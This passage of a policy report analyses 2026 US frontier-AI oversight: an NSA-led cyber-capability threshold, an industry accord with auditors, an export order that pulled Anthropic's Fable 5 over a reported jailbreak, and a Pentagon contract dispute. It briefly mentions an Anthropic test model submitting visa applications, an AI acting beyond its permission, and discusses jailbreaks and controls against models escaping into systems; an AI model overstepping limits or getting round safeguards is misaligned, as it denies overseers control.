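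The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models" but does not define the term. Section 3 gives officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to choose the score at which a model becomes covered. The Director of the NSA makes that determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, and the head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The order lists Commerce, through the director of NIST, only among the offices to consult about section 3 as a whole, and it does not mention CAISI.

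The order then calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered and give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

In the text, the 30-day period runs up to the planned release to "other trusted partners", although press reports often describe it as a period before public release. The government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public, so officials could have it well over 30 days before ordinary customers do. The word "other" implies that the government is one of the partners.

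Section 3(c) of the order denies authority for licensing, preclearance and permits, but it limits only what officials can do on the basis of that section. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. The Fable 5 suspension therefore did not contradict the order's wording, though it may have gone against its spirit.

The new threshold is based on a test of what a model can do, which measures danger more directly than Biden's count of arithmetic operations. But Biden's threshold was public and the new one is secret, so a developer has to approach the government to find out where its model stands. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" but makes no provision for telling the public.

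Coverage also depends only on a model's cyber capability. A model that could give excellent advice on making a pathogen, or evade its developer's control, would fall outside the framework if it were poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, meaning getting models to act on human values, to AI security, which concerns threats such as cyberattacks. The narrower focus is consistent with the suspicion that officials would be quickest to examine the capability they can also use.

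Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in form but emphasizes how much administrative machinery it creates. It also describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's work. Trump's order provides for a government review of models but imposes no duty on developers, whereas Biden's required them to report and did not provide for a review of each model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is therefore also wrong to present the order as a return to Biden's approach.

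The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may be asked detailed questions about a model's architecture and training data. The government would then hold a valuable collection of these details, which would attract attackers.

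### The memorandum of the same week

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the military and intelligence use of AI. It rescinds and replaces NSM-25, including the earlier memorandum's allocation of testing work. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The new memorandum's fifteen addressees include the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA, but not the Commerce Secretary.

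The memorandum links testing models to using them much more closely than the order does. It directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff can use. Agencies have 120 days to change their purchasing procedures to do this. Within the same period, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work, at the appropriate classification level.

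Those methods are for systems that the government uses, while the order's benchmark is for models that a company is about to release. The two jobs are formally separate, but the NSA has a part in both, and testing how well a model attacks networks will also give the agency a good idea of whether it wants to buy the model. Neither document forbids the agency to use what it learns in one job for the other. The order does require the access framework to include confidentiality and limits on use, so whether the agency can share findings between the two jobs may depend largely on how those limits are worded.

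The memorandum also directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology, including from rivals who try to copy a model by training on its answers. The partnerships can include intelligence about threats, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, and research that companies could not do alone. A developer worried about Chinese spies has good reason to accept, and safety advocates have asked for much of this. The arrangement also gives a security agency a regular presence in the company.

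A harsher provision requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Most of those policies are instructions to agencies, such as adopting AI quickly, so it isn't obvious what a company would have to do to violate them. One policy clearly does apply to companies, since it says that none may be able to disable or materially change, without the government's knowledge and approval, a system on which the armed forces depend. Others are open to interpretation. An official could perhaps argue that a developer which keeps declining early access is obstructing the policy of making frontier models available without delay. That reading would be strained, but a company with large federal contracts might not want to risk losing them.

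### Commerce and the intelligence agencies

Between October 2024 and June 2026, the lead on the most important capability test passed from the Commerce Department to the NSA. The official texts record the transfer but omit most of the argument about which agency should lead, though the case for each is not hard to make.

The NSA knows how skilled attackers operate and can compare a model's performance with real operations. Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on its questions. CAISI and its predecessor, however, had existing relationships with the companies, a remit that covered biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and a parent agency that routinely publishes its methods. A company may also speak more frankly about a model's weaknesses to Commerce, which has no operational interest in them.

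One provision of the order favours repairing software flaws over exploiting them. The provision creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to find and confirm flaws and get patches distributed. However, section 3 does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws it finds while testing a model.

Commerce also remains involved. The June order does not cancel CAISI's agreements, and a month later the Congressional Research Service found that it was still unclear which organizations should carry out technical work such as developing the benchmark. Representative Gottheimer's bill would split the roles again, with Commerce issuing regulations and the NSA conducting tests. The administration has the NSA's director decide what counts as a covered model, but that decision has no direct legal consequence for a company, and models still need to be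 tested for pathogen risks.

### The Accord

The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the five leading developers and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It moved much of the checking into the companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A further order that day told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents.

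The Accord is a page long, and Trump calls it "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, lists the four layers of oversight that the signatories promise for each company: internal controls that monitor what its models can do, a team to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee that supervises the team.

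Reports conflict on whether the promises might become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House was considering giving the framework legal force, while El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* says Trump had ruled out federal regulation.

The design borrows from corporate finance, where outside auditors check a company's accounts and report to a committee of its board. But financial auditors work under securities law and common accounting standards, and a regulator can punish them for a bad audit. The Accord has nothing equivalent. An auditor that a developer hires, and can presumably dismiss, will find it hard to be strict. Of all the examiners in this history, such an auditor poses the least danger to a company's independence from its government's strategy, because it has no interest in using the model against a foreign network,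 but it may also do the least for public safety.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced Clayton's task force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The NSA and the health department are among the members, according to *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a report by the Croatian broadcaster N1 on the charter that Politico obtained. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advises on national security, and venture capitalist David Sacks advises on technology.

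The charter calls for a report on AI risks, focusing on civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. It also directs the group to consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would be the first binding federal duty aimed at frontier developers since Biden's order. Among Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Gottheimer wondered whether it would turn out to be public relations.

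*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the group commissioned a study from the President's council of science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The study's scope is broader than the June order's because it again includes biology and loss of control.

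No new laws or rules came up at the meeting, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the group's leaders, who had just dealt with their first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The leaders cited no statute or published rule specifying what a company must report or how soon, so a company can't know when a notification is late. It can legally ignore the demand, but it has to guess at the consequences.

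The tasks went mostly to security officials. Stan reports that Michael will build the system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord. Kupor, who is not a security official, has said the most about testing. In an interview reported by MeriTalk, he said that developers must test their products before release and that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still verify the results and take enforcement action. Like Clayton, he counts on existing liability laws, but these mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

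On 3 December members of the group met the signatories to set dates. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
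- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for their controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

The dates make the promises checkable for the first time, since anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. They are less useful for judging quality, because if the minimum standards are the companies' own, as the word "internal" suggests, an auditor could certify full compliance with a weak standard. The companies' arrangements should also be in place about two weeks before the group's report is due, which will make it easier for the group to recommend leaving them unchanged.

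### Who held the function, and whether it was binding

| Measure | What companies were to do | Who led for the government | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, 2023 | Report training plans, weight security and their own test results | Commerce | Yes, until January 2025 |
| NSM-25, 2024 | Offer models for testing | Commerce, with the NSA on classified cyber tests and Energy on nuclear risks | No |
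| Order 14409, June 2026 | Give up to 30 days' early access to covered models | The NSA on the threshold; Treasury, the NSA and CISA on the framework | No |
| Accord, September 2026 | Set up controls, auditors and a board committee | The Director of National Intelligence and the National Cyber Director | No |

This record supports premises 2 and 3 about as well as one country's history can. When the government decided that cyber capability was the urgent problem, it turned to the NSA, which had the classified expertise, and the civilian testers became one of several offices to consult. The record also supports premise 4, because the NSA's early access to new models came in the same week as an instruction to get such models to intelligence and military staff quickly.

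The record does not support the claim that binding rules caused the shift from Commerce to the NSA. Commerce was in charge when companies had a legal duty, and the NSA took over when they had none, under a President who campaigns against AI regulation. AI capability better explains the timing, because the order came in the months when Anthropic's Mythos had made automated hacking a concern for heads of state. There is also some support for the view that a lack of law invites discretion, since a statute would replace the sort of demand for prompt notification that now has no rule behind it.

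The sequence began under the binding order, which commissioned NSM-25, the memorandum that gave the NSA its first testing role. Defenders of the argument can fairly point to this, and fifteen months under one administration is too short to show what a lasting statute would do. But NSM-25 gave the NSA a limited role alongside a civilian lead, and the larger shift came after the duty had ended.

Premise 5, on bargaining over approvals, remains untested because no federal tester can formally hold up a release. The closest substitute is the June memorandum's threat to contracts, which relies on the government's power as a customer and would not require a regulator.

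Under the charter, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the group beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to another agency. If the report recommends a legal duty to notify and Wiles sends the work to Commerce, the United States would again have a binding rule administered by a civilian agency. If the duty is adopted but the system stays with Michael at the Pentagon, that would be the first clear American case of premise 3.

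## Export controls and who may use a model

Federal testers have no formal power to delay a model's release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market three days after their release. According to the government, Anthropic had just refused a request to fix or withdraw the public version. The episode is early evidence on whether a company can refuse a voluntary request from officials.

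### How export law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of controlled items, and companies must apply for a licence, which officials can refuse, before sending one to certain countries.

Commerce can go beyond the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which notifies it that a named export now needs a licence. The letter is private and does not necessarily apply to the company's competitors. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

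The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". A chip maker that shows controlled designs to a foreign engineer in its California office may need the same licence it would need to send them to her country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

Export controls fit model weights fairly well, because a developer that copies the weights to a server in Paris has sent something abroad. With remote access, a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets an answer back, but the weights stay where they are and the developer can cut the customer off at any time.

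Commerce has long held that remote access is not an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by Mayer Brown lawyers on Mondaq, cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The article adds that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give Commerce authority to control remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce lacks this authority now but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes writes into law a power that an agency already claims.

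The Biden administration tried to control weights through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It created an export category for the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers do not release them. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, the same as in Biden's reporting duty. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was dropping the rule. The Mayer Brown lawyers call the result a policy of non-enforcement, and Tech Policy Press also describes the category for weights as existing but unenforced. Even if enforced, the rule would not have settled the Fable 5 case, because it covered the transfer of weights and Anthropic's customers only used the model remotely.

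### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organizations the model for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior officials on Thursday. It is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to look for one (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

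The two sides' accounts of Friday, 12 June could both be true, but they give very different impressions of how much chance Anthropic had to respond. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details.

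The is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The Anthropic source said the 90-minute deadline had passed hours earlier, but the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying this letter. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

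The order took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that one American customer, Legion LegalTech, whose software team is in Canada, sued to overturn the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential."

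Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June and talks continued daily. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of cleared organizations "at any time". Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had remained offline, became available to the public again the next day.

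### Why the government acted

White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's version the day after the order. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. The administration then issued the control "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say that Anthropic could have avoided the order by engaging more deeply. Multiple sources in the article also say that officials had told the company this release would be the first test of Trump's June order on early access.

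Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second concern, that an organization linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which could let China copy the model. Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned of this. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations and that it bars use of its products from inside China.

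In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. Before launch, Anthropic's own teams and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no frontier developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

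The two sides agree that a weakness existed and that Anthropic did not pull the model when asked, but they disagree about how serious the weakness was. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including competitors' models, could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to the privacy association IAPP. Anthropic also says testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Much of this evidence comes from the company, but the government has published no technical case against it.

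The best reply came from an official cited by Nolan, who said that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none was as capable as Mythos. A safeguard gap does matter more when the model is more dangerous. But if Anthropic is right that this gap exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, the official's point justifies watching for the next jailbreak more than a recall over this one.

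### The legal basis

Accounts of the law conflict, partly because some lawyers wrote before they had seen the letter. Just Security, for instance, pointed to Commerce's power over exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. According to the Mayer Brown lawyers in Mondaq, Lutnick actually relied on two other provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
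- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation is a poor match for the order because it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person anywhere. A Canadian programmer therefore needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but know of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

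Four House members, two from each party, raised procedural questions in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

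The hardest question is whether using a model remotely is an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about the transfer of technology to cover mere use. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that the government could instead argue that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, even if access to the model does not. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters failed to block those answers, so the legal question would depend on the technical dispute about the filters. Because Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, a court may never rule on it.

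### The terms of return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Commerce can bring the licence requirement back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, but Lutnick did not set criteria for doing so or provide for a hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane points out.

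Anthropic's own announcement went further, saying the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, a large allocation of computing power for government testing and research, and advance copies of its reports on threats. Dedicated teams would work on "shared government priorities". It is hard to tell from outside how much of this Commerce demanded and how much Anthropic volunteered. The company said it was building on nearly two years of joint testing. It also had reasons to be generous, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of another shutdown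 could hinder the sale.

The five questions from the start of this report show where the episode moved the company.

| Question | Before 12 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on permitted uses? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a stricter filter that it built while working with officials |
| Who decides on release? | Anthropic, after voluntary testing | Anthropic, after fuller early access, while Commerce keeps the option of a new licence requirement |
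| Who decides who gets the model? | Anthropic | Anthropic for Fable 5; Anthropic and the government together for Mythos 5 |
| What must it tell the state and the public? | No binding federal duty to report | Malicious activity to the state, under terms that the public cannot read |
| Can it disagree openly? | Yes | Yes, but Commerce alone judges whether it has kept its commitments |

The biggest change is in who gets the model. The evidence is mixed on whether companies can dissent. Anthropic criticized the order publicly within hours and still got its models back, which a company under full control could not have done. But officials say they imposed the order because Amodei turned down their request. A company that has seen this will treat the next request differently, even if officials call it optional.

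### Safety regulation or foreign policy

The export order on Fable 5 began with a safety concern. According to the government, officials first asked for a fix or a withdrawal that would have applied to every user, as a product-safety agency would have. The order itself looks more like foreign policy, because it allowed an American criminal to keep using the model but barred a British hospital from using it. That may be only because officials relied on export law, which is about foreigners, and had no statute governing the release of models to use instead.

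The way access returned is harder to explain by safety alone. American organizations came first, and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 while allied governments waited. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A safety regulator would have no reason to mention American leadership. So a safety concern prompted the order, and strategic aims shaped who got the models back.

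The order fails the other half of the test of grounds more clearly, because no published standard existed. The closest thing to one was the same anonymous official's remark that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. It is less certain whether the order also singled Anthropic out. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether he was seeing an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied any link between the order and that dispute. OpenAI's case gives his denial some support, since the company had no such dispute and still limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

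Whether a statutory release standard would have led to the same decision depends on what it measured. Fable 5 would have failed a rule against any jailbreak, but so would every other frontier model. A rule based on how much danger a jailbreak adds would probably have let it stay on sale. Anthropic has proposed a scale of this kind with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. Anthropic has an interest in this scale because the comparison with existing tools is also its main defence of Fable 5.

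A statute would probably also include an emergency power, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. Officials who feared that a Chinese group was already inside the model would have used it, and might have suspended Fable 5 on the same Friday. But what followed would have been different if the law required written reasons, a time limit and a way to appeal. Commerce could make some improvement even without Congress. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest that it could publish a control in a holding category of the export list, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government.

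### Allies, alliances and American exports

The episode showed allied governments that a decision in Washington could remove a tool their hospitals and companies were using. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but this gave Britain no say in whether British users kept access to the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on Washington.

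Mythos 5 remained the more sensitive case. At the end of June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners, so an ally that wanted the model had to satisfy both the company and the US government. Semafor reports that Washington worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic's choice of a customer in an allied country, made for the company's own reasons, had become a matter of US foreign policy.

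The government also uses access as an inducement. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers. Selected packages can get federal financing and diplomatic help. Applying is voluntary, and developers that stay out lose only this support. The programme aims to make other countries rely on American technology, but the same department also switched off Fable 5 abroad. Each suspension undermines the programme's aim by giving foreign buyers a reason to look elsewhere.

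Developers have also sought ties with foreign governments. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government, and OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other states build data centres and adopt its products. No American law required any of this, so it was integration by choice, like Firm B's targeting work. The companies wanted customers, computing capacity and influence, although OpenAI also presented its programme as a way to spread AI on democratic terms, in coordination with Washington.

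OpenAI's reported partnership with NATO would bring a developer closer to national security strategy, because the customer is a military alliance. The partnership alone would not show that the United States had directed the company to serve NATO, since a developer can want defence customers for commercial reasons. But most people who work for NATO and its member governments are foreign persons under American export law, so if Commerce sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, the company would need a licence to keep serving them, regardless of its contract with the alliance.

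OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was only partly voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider release and, Axios reports, described such reviews as unsustainable. No public order compelled OpenAI to comply, but the request came while Fable 5 was offline, when OpenAI could see what might happen to a developer that refused.

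## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

Anthropic had already refused a government request once in 2026, more than three months before the Fable 5 order. The Pentagon, then a customer, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would allow every lawful use except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Officials responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two laws. One federal court struck down the first designation, and another upheld the second.

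### The terms and the demand

A usage policy lists what a customer promises not to do with a product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for military work was looser than its ordinary one, permitting offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always barred the two disputed uses. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, so the policy was only a contractual promise. As a separate safeguard, Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests.

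The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic was also the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions.

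Anthropic had different reasons for each restriction. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be, and a developer is well placed to judge the reliability of its own product. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators did not foresee when they wrote the existing law. This last concern is a criticism of the law itself, which a supplier has no special authority to correct.

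On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order was public and covered all suppliers, so it did not single out Anthropic. Judged by its grounds, it was a general rule with a strategic aim, like export controls on chips.

### What the other developers accepted

The January instruction also applied to new contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, Google and xAI did not resist the clause as Anthropic did.

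OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the news site The Information later published. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was taking business that Anthropic had just lost. A developer can accept "all lawful uses" in a contract and still restrict a model through training or filters, so readers cannot tell from the clause alone how much control the developer has given up. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief in support of Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

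### From ultimatum to designation

From December 2025 to early March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, traded draft contract language in emails that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes as consistently respectful. The public argument was sharper. In January, Amodei published a long essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

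The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

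The second threat would have left Anthropic no lawful way to refuse, since a company must fill a valid order under the Act or face penalties. Rozenshtein argued that the exact demand would have mattered. Because Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual, Hegseth could have demanded the existing model on different terms, which is a more modest demand than making the company train a new model without its usual refusals. No court has ruled on either demand, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

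The two threats also seem to contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They could be consistent if Anthropic's product were indispensable but the company unreliable, which would give a government more reason to compel supply. But officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to want the suspected saboteur's product in their own systems.

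Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, but that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

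Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed the company about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two laws with different wording

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared that a global supply chain would let hostile powers tamper with military technology. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

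| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | Federal agencies generally |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
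| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

Under both laws, Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by any lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim at summary judgment, which decides claims without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

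The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon installs it. The government then dropped Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before use, and many other suppliers could also tamper with their updates. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

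Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps:

- Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any.
- Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said that reorganizations had given his office the job.
- Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

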